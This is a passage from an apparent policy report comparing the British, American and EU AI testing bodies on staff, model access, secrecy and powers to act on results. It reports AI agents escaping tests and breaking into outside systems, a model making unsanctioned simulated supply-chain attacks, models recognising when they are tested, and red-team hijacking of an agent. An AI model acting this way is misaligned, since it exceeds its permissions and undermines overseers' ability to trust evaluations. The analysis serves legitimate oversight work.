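The Commission has responded to complaints about staffing by announcing more hiring. In 2025 the office said it would recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have taken it to about 160. In 2026 it had a total of "more than 140", so it probably either missed its target or lost several people while hiring.

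The AI Office's next hiring round will also be slow. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) asked people to express interest by 8 September 2026 in about 40 jobs that would come up during 2027. Anyone hired will therefore start about four to 15 months after the deadline. Candidates also have to register in a central EU database and pass a multiple-choice test, and passing doesn't guarantee a job. The Commission may postpone or cancel the hiring because it depends on the 2027 budget and the EU's next long-term budget.

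Only one of the four job profiles in the call is technical. The others are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. If the Commission hired equal numbers for each profile, it would gain ten technology specialists, though it may well hire more.

Recruits must be EU citizens and know two EU languages, which narrows the choice further. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that there was an unspoken wish for a mix of backgrounds, though probably no formal quota for each country. A small team has trouble achieving that mix when it also needs, say, an expert in both virology and language models.

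AISI has far fewer restrictions of this kind. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Applicants send a CV and a short statement, then usually take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. AISI does not give an average hiring time.

Security vetting partly undoes this openness. The two lower levels of national security clearance usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every AISI job needs clearance, but an engineer who moves from San Francisco to London might work there for two years before being allowed to handle the secret material that some tests need.

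CAISI hires only US citizens for these jobs. It has a quicker hiring procedure than most federal agencies, called direct-hire authority, for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". NIST used it in February 2026 to recruit for CAISI's Agent Security team, which tests the security of AI agents, so managers did not have to rank all the applicants or give preference to military veterans. The advert was open for less than three weeks, but no public record shows how long the checks and the job offer took after that.

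The job's terms may still put off people from industry. New employees take a drug test and disclose their finances, and an engineer with shares in a former employer may have to sell them or take no part in testing that company's models. Some recruits also serve a trial year and lose the job at the end of it unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest. That is a considerable risk for someone leaving a secure, much better-paid job.

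A larger budget would reduce few of these delays. It could pay for more recruiters and faster interviews, but the three bodies do not control the rules on citizenship, residence and federal employment.

### Departures

CAISI's losses are the most visible, because they include its leaders. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). ABC News mentioned other departures without giving a number. In October, Reuters reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. If they stopped working on tests, that would be a further loss of almost a fifth of CAISI's staff, assuming it has about 16 employees.

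AISI has lost senior people too. By November 2026, its careers page described Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as its former research director. The institute still grew, from about 90 technical staff in August 2025, according to Transformer, to more than 100 by March 2026. Without a figure for departures, we can't tell how many people it hired in that time.

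Temporary contracts guarantee some turnover. The EU's new contract agents start with one year and can stay for at most six. An office with 40 of them would eventually have to replace about seven a year, even if nobody left early. CAISI's advert allowed extensions of up to four years. If all 29 of the specialists it wants to hire had a four-year limit, it would also lose about seven a year. Some of AISI's jobs in 2024 lasted only 12 to 24 months.

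Short contracts suit people who want to return to a university or company, and may make them easier to attract. But the Zero Energy network took five months to build, so someone on a 12-month contract could finish at most two like it. Their successor would have to learn how those networks work before building a harder one.

### Low pay and a shortage of people

Higher pay fills empty posts if enough suitable people exist but prefer to work elsewhere. If there are too few suitable people, higher pay mostly moves them between employers, and the total amount of testing hardly changes.

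Europe shows signs of such a shortage. At least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025, according to Transformer, while Friederike Grosse-Holz had gone from AISI to the office. Each move strengthened one public body and weakened the other. If 20 people at the AI Office spend most of their time on tests, losing two of them removes a tenth of the team's capacity.

AISI can hire both Americans and EU citizens, so it competes for staff with CAISI and the AI Office. Those two hardly compete with each other, since only people with both US and EU citizenship are eligible to work at both. If AISI raised pay, it could therefore run more tests while the AI Office ran fewer. This would still be worthwhile for the public if the people who moved got more done at AISI, which has better access and larger teams.

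Estimates of how many people could do this work are vague. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality was "very small", and that many of these people moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. NIST's "severe shortage" is weaker evidence than it seems, because the phrase comes from the legal condition for using the faster hiring procedure.

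The three bodies could together need about 115 more technical staff, three-quarters as many as the roughly 150 they employ now. AISI would need about 67 of these if the extra £120 million covers three years and it divides its money as before. CAISI wants 29 specialists, and the AI Office might add 20 if half of its new posts are technical. AI companies and non-profit testing groups also want people with the same skills.

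The pool can grow, however, because people from related fields can learn to test models. The Commission will consider strong software engineers who have shown an interest in AI but have not worked on it professionally. AISI takes on junior researchers and treats the experience listed in its adverts as examples, not requirements. Training them takes senior staff some time at first, but unlike poaching, it increases the total supply.

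Evaluation bodies also have to recruit from several fields, because a cyber test needs people who can break into networks and a biological test needs people who have worked with viruses. AI companies compete hardest for machine-learning researchers, so higher public pay may do more to attract biologists and other experts whose alternative is a university salary.

At its present size and pay, AISI may not be short of candidates. In late November 2026, a month after the government promised it £120 million, its website listed no technical vacancies. An employer that could not find suitable people would normally leave its adverts up. AISI may have been between hiring rounds, since applications for the red team had closed on 30 September. But the lack of adverts is easier to explain if AISI had filled the posts it could afford than if it was failing to fill them.

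More money would probably help AISI hire more staff, at least at first. CAISI could also use money to hire, but only up to the pay ceiling and only if candidates trust that the center will last. A larger salary budget alone would help the AI Office least, because its fixed grades prevent it from offering an outstanding candidate much more. It needs faster selection and more freedom over pay, or it has to buy the skills from outside.

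### Ways around the shortage

Secondments let a public body borrow people it could not hire permanently. AISI offered them in 2024 and still mentioned them in its 2026 benefits. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows agencies to borrow staff from universities and some other organisations, and federal agencies can lend employees to one another without charge. IFP recommends both for CAISI as stopgaps but considers them too small and piecemeal to sustain even its limited plan of $26 million a year. An agency that lends an official also has to do without them.

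CAISI can bring in guest researchers and work with non-profit organisations, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* page. NIST routinely supplements its permanent workforce with postdoctoral fellows, students and contractors. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a non-profit NIST Foundation, which could raise money from companies and philanthropists for fellowships. The foundation could make CAISI jobs more attractive without drawing on CAISI's budget. But if AI companies donated, they would be helping to pay the people who test their products.

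Contractors have helped more than either of these so far. They can pay their staff market rates, so hiring them is a legal way around a government pay scale. All three bodies already use them, and NIST planned to spend more of CAISI's 2027 increase on contracts than on pay. IFP sets contracts and grants at only 10 percent of the cost of staff and overhead, but it keeps its staffing estimates low because outsiders can do much of the research on hidden backdoors and on attacks against models.

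Contracts solve the pay problem better than the shortage of people. CAISI and the AI Office, for example, both rely on SecureBio's specialists.

Other government agencies already employ some of the experts CAISI needs. IFP expects CAISI to develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which would let it hire fewer people. Those experts would probably have security clearances already, so this could save time as well as money. But they know more about weapons than about language models, so CAISI would still need staff who know both well enough to turn an expert's question into a fair test.

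Grants to outside researchers work more slowly. A doctoral student whom AISI funds today may be able to run tests for it in three or four years. Unlike most of the other methods, grants increase the supply of skilled people, but AI companies can hire the graduates too.

AI can take over part of the work. AISI's red team builds automated tools that attack a model's safeguards, including a published algorithm called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Once such a tool works, it can try far more attacks than a person could. CAISI's automated search for cheating saves labour at a later stage.

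The savings from automation depend on how often a body reuses its tests. On the earlier estimates, Zero Energy cost $560,000 to build and $54,000 in labour for each analysis. Automating the whole analysis would save only 9 percent of the labour if AISI tested one model, but almost half if it tested ten. Staff would still have to check the automated findings, so the saving would be smaller. AI agents that could build reliable test networks would save far more.

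## Access to models

AISI and CAISI both depend on developers to share their models voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, although AISI had its usual budget and staff. The White House wanted American agencies to examine new models before foreign partners did, and a larger British budget would not have changed that. The EU AI Office has had a legal right to demand access since August, but it does not appear to have used that power to test a model yet.

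### What each kind of access reveals

Evaluators may get no more than an ordinary customer account, or they may get the model's complete internal files.

| Access | What the tester receives | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product that any customer can use | How the model and its safeguards behave in normal use, and which tricks get round the safeguards |
| Early release | The model before launch | The same findings, while the developer can still fix a problem or delay |
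| Safeguards removed | A version that rarely refuses | Whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or only declines to use it |
| Reasoning records | The model's full written reasoning, not a summary | Clues to why it failed or succeeded, including signs of cheating |
| Internal details | The model's files, and sometimes its training data | A chance to look for causes inside the model and to retrain it |

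Early release concerns timing, so it can be combined with any other kind of access. For its November test of GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI had both early release and a version without cyber safeguards.

A model's score is much harder to interpret when its safeguards are in place. Suppose a model refuses 15 of 20 hacking tasks and completes three of the other five. Its true success rate could be anywhere from 15 percent, if it would have failed all the tasks it refused, to 90 percent, if it would have completed them all. A tester with only the public version cannot tell where in that range the true rate falls.

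*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts access into three levels. With "black-box" access, a tester can only send questions and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's workings, such as its raw reasoning and the probability it gave to each word, and may let the tester train it further. "White-box" access includes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the developer's own test results. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert expect white-box access to give the most accurate picture of a model's risks, partly because a tester who sees only questions and answers can easily misjudge what caused a particular answer.

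Each higher level of access also exposes more of the developer's secrets. The paper, which Google funded, covers private evaluators, not governments, but a government tester who can see the weights could leak them too.

### Voluntary agreements in Britain and the United States

AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and giving it that power would require a new law, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Companies have still given it a lot of access. In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the House of Commons that AISI had worked with "all the frontier companies" before they released models, including Anthropic on Mythos (parliamentary record, Westminster Brief). In July he told Parliament that AISI received early access to recent leading models from Google DeepMind and other developers (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory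 AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*).

These statements are hard to check because there is no public list of the models that AISI asked for and did not get. According to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee was already concerned in 2024 by reports that AISI could not test some models before release, although developers had agreed to such testing at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

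CAISI's predecessor signed its first two voluntary agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST announced that the agreements would provide access to major new models before and after release. It did not say how many days before release access would begin, or whether the companies would remove safeguards or share reasoning records. British ministers have described AISI's arrangements in equally general terms, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company that allows four days of testing has kept its promise.

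The US government has since taken more control over who sees new models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an executive order that supports the state's claim to assess a model before anyone else. In July 2026 CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the latest models (the story also appeared as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration had asked OpenAI, for instance, to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve companies' releases. Even so, a developer that refused to let CAISI test a model would now take a bigger risk than in 2024, whatever the terms of the written agreement.

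### The dispute of September and October 2026

Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model AISI had no chance to test before release. On 22 September, less than two weeks after that report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get access to these models either.

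Politico reported the reason two days after the launches: the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic seemed to have complied, but it was less clear what OpenAI had done.

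On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

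Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The wait for Mythos 5.1 was probably longer. Anthropic had withheld it by 9 September, so AISI waited at least 32 days if it received the model only after the reversal. At £60 million a year, AISI spends about £2.8 million in 17 days. Doubling that spending would have paid for more work on other models and new tests, but not for any time with Mythos 5.1.

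The interruption resulted from a decision in Washington that neither AISI nor the companies made. It was short, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its November launch, but the next interruption could last longer.

### Testing windows of a few days

A developer that shares a model may do so late. AISI's attempts on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra took four days and ended only days before OpenAI launched the model. It is unclear whether OpenAI limited AISI to four days or AISI needed no more time. A developer that learns of a problem a few days before launch can tighten a safeguard, but it cannot retrain the model without delaying the launch.

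Four days is also too short for two of the three depths of testing in AISI's 2024 plan, leaving only the automated tests. A larger budget could pay for more of those, but it would not let a specialist spend three weeks probing the model.

The EU's code of practice for AI companies tries to deal with this. Companies that sign it promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to model versions without safeguards and to internal details where appropriate. But Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has agreed on what "sufficient" means. A company could consider a week of access sufficient, for example, and an evaluator could reasonably think it too short.

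### Claude Mythos Preview in Washington

American agencies have also had trouble getting access to models. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected partners because of its skill at finding software flaws. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend the country's critical infrastructure, still did not have it, according to IFP, although AISI, a foreign body, had already tested it.

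The cost of using the model is very unlikely to have been the obstacle. A hundred attempts at a cyber test would cost about $17,000 at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on Zero Energy, or $170,000 if Mythos Preview were ten times as expensive. It is unclear whether CISA lacked an arrangement with the company, permission, or someone in government whose job was to get it the model.

CISA would mainly have used the model to find and fix weaknesses, whereas CAISI and AISI measure what a model can do. RUSI treats access for defenders and evaluators as separate questions, and a company might sensibly answer them differently. But defenders and evaluators face the same difficulty if the developer decides who gets the model.

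IFP uses the episode to argue that CAISI needs $84 million a year. That budget would not by itself have given CISA access to the model, though more staff might have helped indirectly, for example by giving other agencies one place to go for access and advice.

### The EU's legal powers

The EU AI Office can obtain information from companies without their voluntary cooperation. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents the Act requires a company to keep, and any other information it needs to check whether the company is complying. It must state the purpose of its request and set a deadline.

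Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model itself if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or if it is investigating a serious risk at EU level, in particular after a warning from its scientific panel. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can then appoint outside experts, and the Commission can demand access through the model's ordinary programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". On paper, these powers cover most of the kinds of access in the table above.

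Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these powers with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, roughly 30 times what the AI Office spends on testing in a year. This gives a small office considerable leverage, but the Act does not require companies to wait for a test before releasing a model.

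So far, the Commission is known to have used these powers only to ask questions. The first formal requests, sent in August, required companies with the most advanced models to answer extra questions about their risks, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Henna Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first time the Commission had used its new powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)), or more than 30 according to the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web (*Bruselas manda sus premières cartas del AI Act* (2026)). The two units that carry out the Act have 71 people, about two for each company that has to reply.

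Some of the questions concerned two incidents from the summer, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already voluntarily sent documents to the office. The office found these insufficient and made formal requests, which also covered external evaluation, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch.

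Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), and it does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 by early December. Poor answers to the formal requests would give the Commission grounds for an evaluation. Having enough people to test a model would then matter more than being able to demand one.

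### What money can do

A testing body can always buy the lowest level of access, a customer account, once a model is on sale in its country. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations, so even this level of access was not on sale in Britain.

Money helps public bodies get deeper access to models mainly by easing companies' worries about security. Developers restrict access partly because outside testing creates security risks. Hurel and colleagues list seven, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the test should have ended. A public body can reduce these risks with secure rooms, separate computers and staff who monitor who has used what. Five security engineers at £200,000 each would cost £1 million a year, less than 2 percent of AISI's planned budget but about 13 percent of CAISI's. AISI has a particular reason to spend on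 security, because AI agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations in 2026.

Good staff also give companies a reason to share. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Developers get that work free. A company gains less from a tester who asks for its most sensitive files and finds nothing its own team had missed.

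More funding for CAISI might even improve AISI's access to models. If the White House again insists on testing models first, AISI will have to wait for the American review to finish. CAISI has perhaps 16 employees and could probably finish sooner with more, assuming that it does the review and that the White House then lets AISI have the models. This is speculative, but it is one of the few ways a larger budget could have shortened the wait in September.

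### The arguments over compulsory access

The September dispute strengthened the case for a British law. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten gaps in the country's rules (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). It praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before their release, or that anything will be done if a company and the government disagree about a model's safety. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, had asked in May whether it was time to review the voluntary approach.

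Ministers, however, have been moving away from legislation. In an earlier response to Parliament, the government promised binding rules for the most powerful models and a legal basis for AISI, though the legal basis was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers (SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). Narayan was still open to legislation in July 2026. In December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to technology developed abroad.

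Reynolds's worry is plausible, because a company could launch late in Britain or not at all. The EU offers a partial test. If developers keep releasing their best models there despite Article 92, the threat will look weaker, but Britain on its own would still have less bargaining power, because the EU is a much larger market that companies are less willing to leave.

Supporters of the voluntary system can also point out that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before launch with the cyber safeguards off, while the AI Office, despite its powers, has published no such test. A company that fears a fine may send its lawyers and hand over the minimum. But the comparison is unfair to the EU, whose powers were only four months old in December, while AISI has had three years to build relationships. And when the AI Office relied on the goodwill of OpenAI and Anthropic, they gave it too little information about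 their own security failures. Voluntary sharing probably works best when the company expects to benefit from the result.

A British law might not have helped in September, because the companies would have had to choose between a British legal demand and a request from their own government. If the law covered only models on sale in Britain, it would not have applied to Mythos 5.1 at all. Legal powers are more useful against a company that refuses access for commercial reasons, grants it too late, or leaves the safeguards on. A law could set a minimum of, say, two weeks with an unrestricted version and let AISI negotiate for more.

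In the United States, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Like the bills to expand CAISI, it will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

### Models that anyone can download

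None of this applies to open-weight models. A testing body that has the weights gets most of what white-box access offers, though usually not the training data or the developer's own test results. It can also test the model for as long as it likes.

The number of tests on open-weight models depends on staff and compute, and money can buy both. CAISI can spend a larger budget on Chinese open-weight models without signing new agreements. IFP considers the search for hidden backdoors in models an open research problem, on which CAISI could employ many more people before returns fell much.

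Testers usually start work on an open-weight model the day it is released, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A warning may still help governments and companies prepare, but it comes too late to stop the release. Because open-weight models trail the best closed ones, a body that tested only open-weight models would learn about the most dangerous new skills months after they first appeared.

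## Whether results are reliable, published and acted on

A body with enough staff, compute and models can still produce results that are wrong, that hardly anybody sees or that developers ignore. If a body completes 12 tests a year, three-quarters of them give sound results and developers act on a third of those, the year's work leads to three changes. Doubling the number of tests would raise that to six, but so would getting developers to act on two-thirds of the sound results. That might depend more on a new law or a better relationship with developers than on a bigger budget.

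### What a low score proves

A success proves that a model can do a task, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failure proves much less because the tester may not have done enough to bring out the model's full ability. Evaluators call this work elicitation. It includes writing clear instructions, supplying the right tools and letting the model try again after a mistake.

Part of the problem is statistical, and money can mostly fix that part by paying for more attempts. If a model fails all of 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 5 percent or higher takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out 1 percent or more takes 299. At $168 an attempt, the median on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $10,000 and $50,000. Rates this low still matter because attackers can also try repeatedly. An attacker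 whose model succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, which would cost less than $3,400.

But running a clumsy set-up 299 times only measures precisely what the model can do with that set-up. Building a better one takes time and skilled people, and the people who know most about a new model's quirks usually work for its developer. Money helps only to the extent that a body can hire skilled people and the developer is willing to share what it knows.

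Tests also have to be safe, which can make them less realistic. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI checked whether the model would attack systems it had no permission to touch. AI agents had done this to real targets during earlier tests, so AISI had language models simulate the whole environment to keep the model from reaching a real computer, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. That ranking is more reliable than any single attack rate, because AISI could compare the models in simulations. It is less certain how often GPT-6 Astra would attack on a real network, and AISI had also turned off the filters meant to block such attacks.

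According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A finding that a model behaved well is weaker if the model may have known it was being tested. AISI's finding on Zero Energy still stands, because a model cannot fake breaking into a network.

A better-funded body could build more realistic tests, but nobody knows how much those tests would reduce this problem. AISI said in late November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes technical guidance that AISI published in October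 on gaps in how developers train and evaluate their most advanced models. Research money might close some of these gaps, but it can't be relied on to do so by a given date, whereas $50,000 will reliably buy about 300 more attempts.

### The halt in American reports

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. The story came from several unnamed people familiar with the matter and was relayed in Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. The only reason reported in the press is national security, which the administration does not seem to have explained in any detail.

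Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November the center was still not publishing, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about it, ABC News reported. The center does not appear to have resumed publishing by early December.

The administration has also kept its testing rules secret. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but did not release it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and in September received 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement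 the administration had made with the group in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore cannot check what CAISI has found or what standard the government is applying.

The halt also undermines NIST's case to Congress for more money, which rested partly on doubling the number of published reports in 2027. If the halt continues, the number will be zero with or without the increase. CAISI could still do twice as much testing for readers inside government, and that work might be valuable, but members of Congress would have to ask for secret briefings to find out what the extra $16 million bought.

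### Secrecy and its costs

Evaluation bodies have good reasons to keep some results secret. A report that explains how a model broke into a network, or which trick defeats its safeguards, can help attackers until somebody fixes the weakness. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. Companies may share more with a tester who can keep a secret, and a government may not want rivals to learn how well it understands their models.

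Most of these reasons apply to methods and details. They are weaker grounds for withholding the conclusion, because the people who have to prepare for a dangerous model mostly work outside government. In *AI cyber threats* (April 2026), the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders that AI models were learning to do hacking work that had once needed rare expertise. According to the law firm Wiggin, they cited AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. In December, after AISI published its results on Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reported. A hospital or a bank could act on either warning without learning how the attack worked.

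Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Readers know that a configuration error helped the models on Zero Energy because AISI disclosed it. They could not allow for a similar error in CAISI's secret reports. Some critics told the Associated Press that officials closer to the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but CAISI cannot easily disprove it while the reports stay secret.

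The Associated Press compared CAISI with the US agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the data. The comparison works for the conclusions, since buyers of cars and of AI systems both need to know which ones are dangerous. It works less well for the details, because a detailed account of a cyberattack may help someone repeat it, while crash data doesn't help anyone cause a crash.

AI companies publish some government evaluation results themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, has two sections on AISI's evaluations. This makes results public at launch, whereas AISI published its own account of the simulated attacks 25 days after the date on the card. But the company decides how to present the findings. Company publication is also unlikely to replace CAISI's reports on Chinese models, because the developers of those models have little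 reason to publish an American agency's criticism.

AISI is more open than CAISI, though Parliament has had trouble reaching it. In July 2026 a House of Commons committee asked for a meeting. AISI did not confirm the request for almost two months, according to a September letter from the Business and Trade Committee (2026) to AISI's head, Henry de Zoete.

### What each body can do with a bad result

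| Body | Legal power over a model | Usual way to get a result acted on |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | None | Advice to the developer and ministers, and publication |
| CAISI | None | Advice to the developer, and pressure from the White House |
| EU AI Office | The Commission can demand changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines | Talks with the company, backed by those powers |

The EU has the strongest powers to act on results. The AI Act lets the Commission require a company to reduce a risk across the EU if the AI Office's evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about it. The Commission can also require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The office may hold talks with the company first, and the Commission can make any promises from those talks binding.

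A bad test result, such as a high score on a hacking test, is not itself illegal and would not lead straight to a fine, however. The company breaks the law if it fails to assess and reduce the risk, or if it disobeys the Commission. To impose a fine of €300 million, the office would have to show that its test was sound and that the company's precautions fell short. The company could contest both in court, so the evidence would have to withstand a hostile expert. This is one reason validity matters more in Brussels than in London, where AISI can publish a result with its caveats and let readers judge.

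CAISI has only voluntary agreements to rely on. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News. CAISI's results could still have a large effect through the White House, which had already asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. But a president can ignore an inconvenient result, and as long as the reports stay secret, the public would probably not find out.

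### Tests that led to changes

Developers have made changes in response to government tests even when the testers had no legal power to require them. In September 2025 OpenAI described two new weaknesses that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer on a customer's behalf. CAISI's testers combined these with a method of hijacking the agent and, in about half of their attempts, took control of the computer it was using. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses within one business day. In the same month Anthropic reported that government testers had found a way past its safeguards, and that it had responded by redesigning them rather than only blocking that method.

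Both accounts come from the developers, which have no reason to publicise advice they rejected. The accounts therefore show that companies sometimes act on government tests, but not how often.

A private test of GPT-6.2 Astra gives a better idea of the timing. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the non-profit received the model on 26 October, three weeks before its launch, and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. One early version, with the outer layer of biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so OpenAI was fixing a backup safeguard rather than a weakness that customers could already have exploited. The final report followed on 13 November,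 four days before the launch.

SecureBio found the problem in four days, but needed two more weeks to receive and test new versions. A body that gets a model only a few days before launch could report the same flaw but have no time to check the fix.

In all three cases the developer changed a product's security or safeguards, and none of the accounts describes a delayed launch. A finding that the model itself is too capable, or that it attacks systems without permission, is much harder to act on, because the developer may have to retrain the model or keep it off the market. That could easily cost many times AISI's yearly budget, so advice is least likely to be enough for findings like these.

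### The debate over AISI's role

British politicians took up this problem in the autumn of 2026. On 23 October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Taylor credited AISI with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but said it was treading "a delicate path".

AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, and a body that could punish them might lose some of it. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found gaps in British rules, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment and of independent checks on companies' safety claims.

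Ministers have not settled the question. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). Narayan compared AISI's task with that of Britain's first factory inspectors. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. Narayan argued that a law is useless without people who have the expertise to apply it. The comparison also works against the government, because AISI, unlike the inspectors, has no law to enforce.

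On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Companies are free to decline. Burnham also wants an international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and AISI is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. If other countries adopted the standards, a company would find it harder to avoid the checks by launching elsewhere, but such an agreement could take years.

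Parliament could also give the powers to a separate regulator, which would use AISI's results as evidence. AISI could then remain a research body. Companies would still know that anything they showed AISI might reach the regulator, so the separation would only partly protect their goodwill towards AISI.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a role for AISI that would give its standards some force through government purchasing. AISI would help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify British firms to carry out the tests. A supplier whose model failed could then lose a contract, even though AISI could not ban the model. This would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff. It would not affect models that a company uses only inside its own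 laboratories. The Commons committee listed such internal use as a separate gap.

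## How much more money could be used, and how fast

If CAISI added 40 employees a year, it could use the increase in its 2027 budget request within about a year. At that pace, it would need about four years to be able to use the $84 million a year that IFP recommends, and AISI would use only about half of its extra £120 million in three years. Both could spend faster by giving more of the money to contractors.

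The three bodies start from very different positions:

| Body | Yearly money | Total staff | Technical staff | Money per employee | Spending on testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
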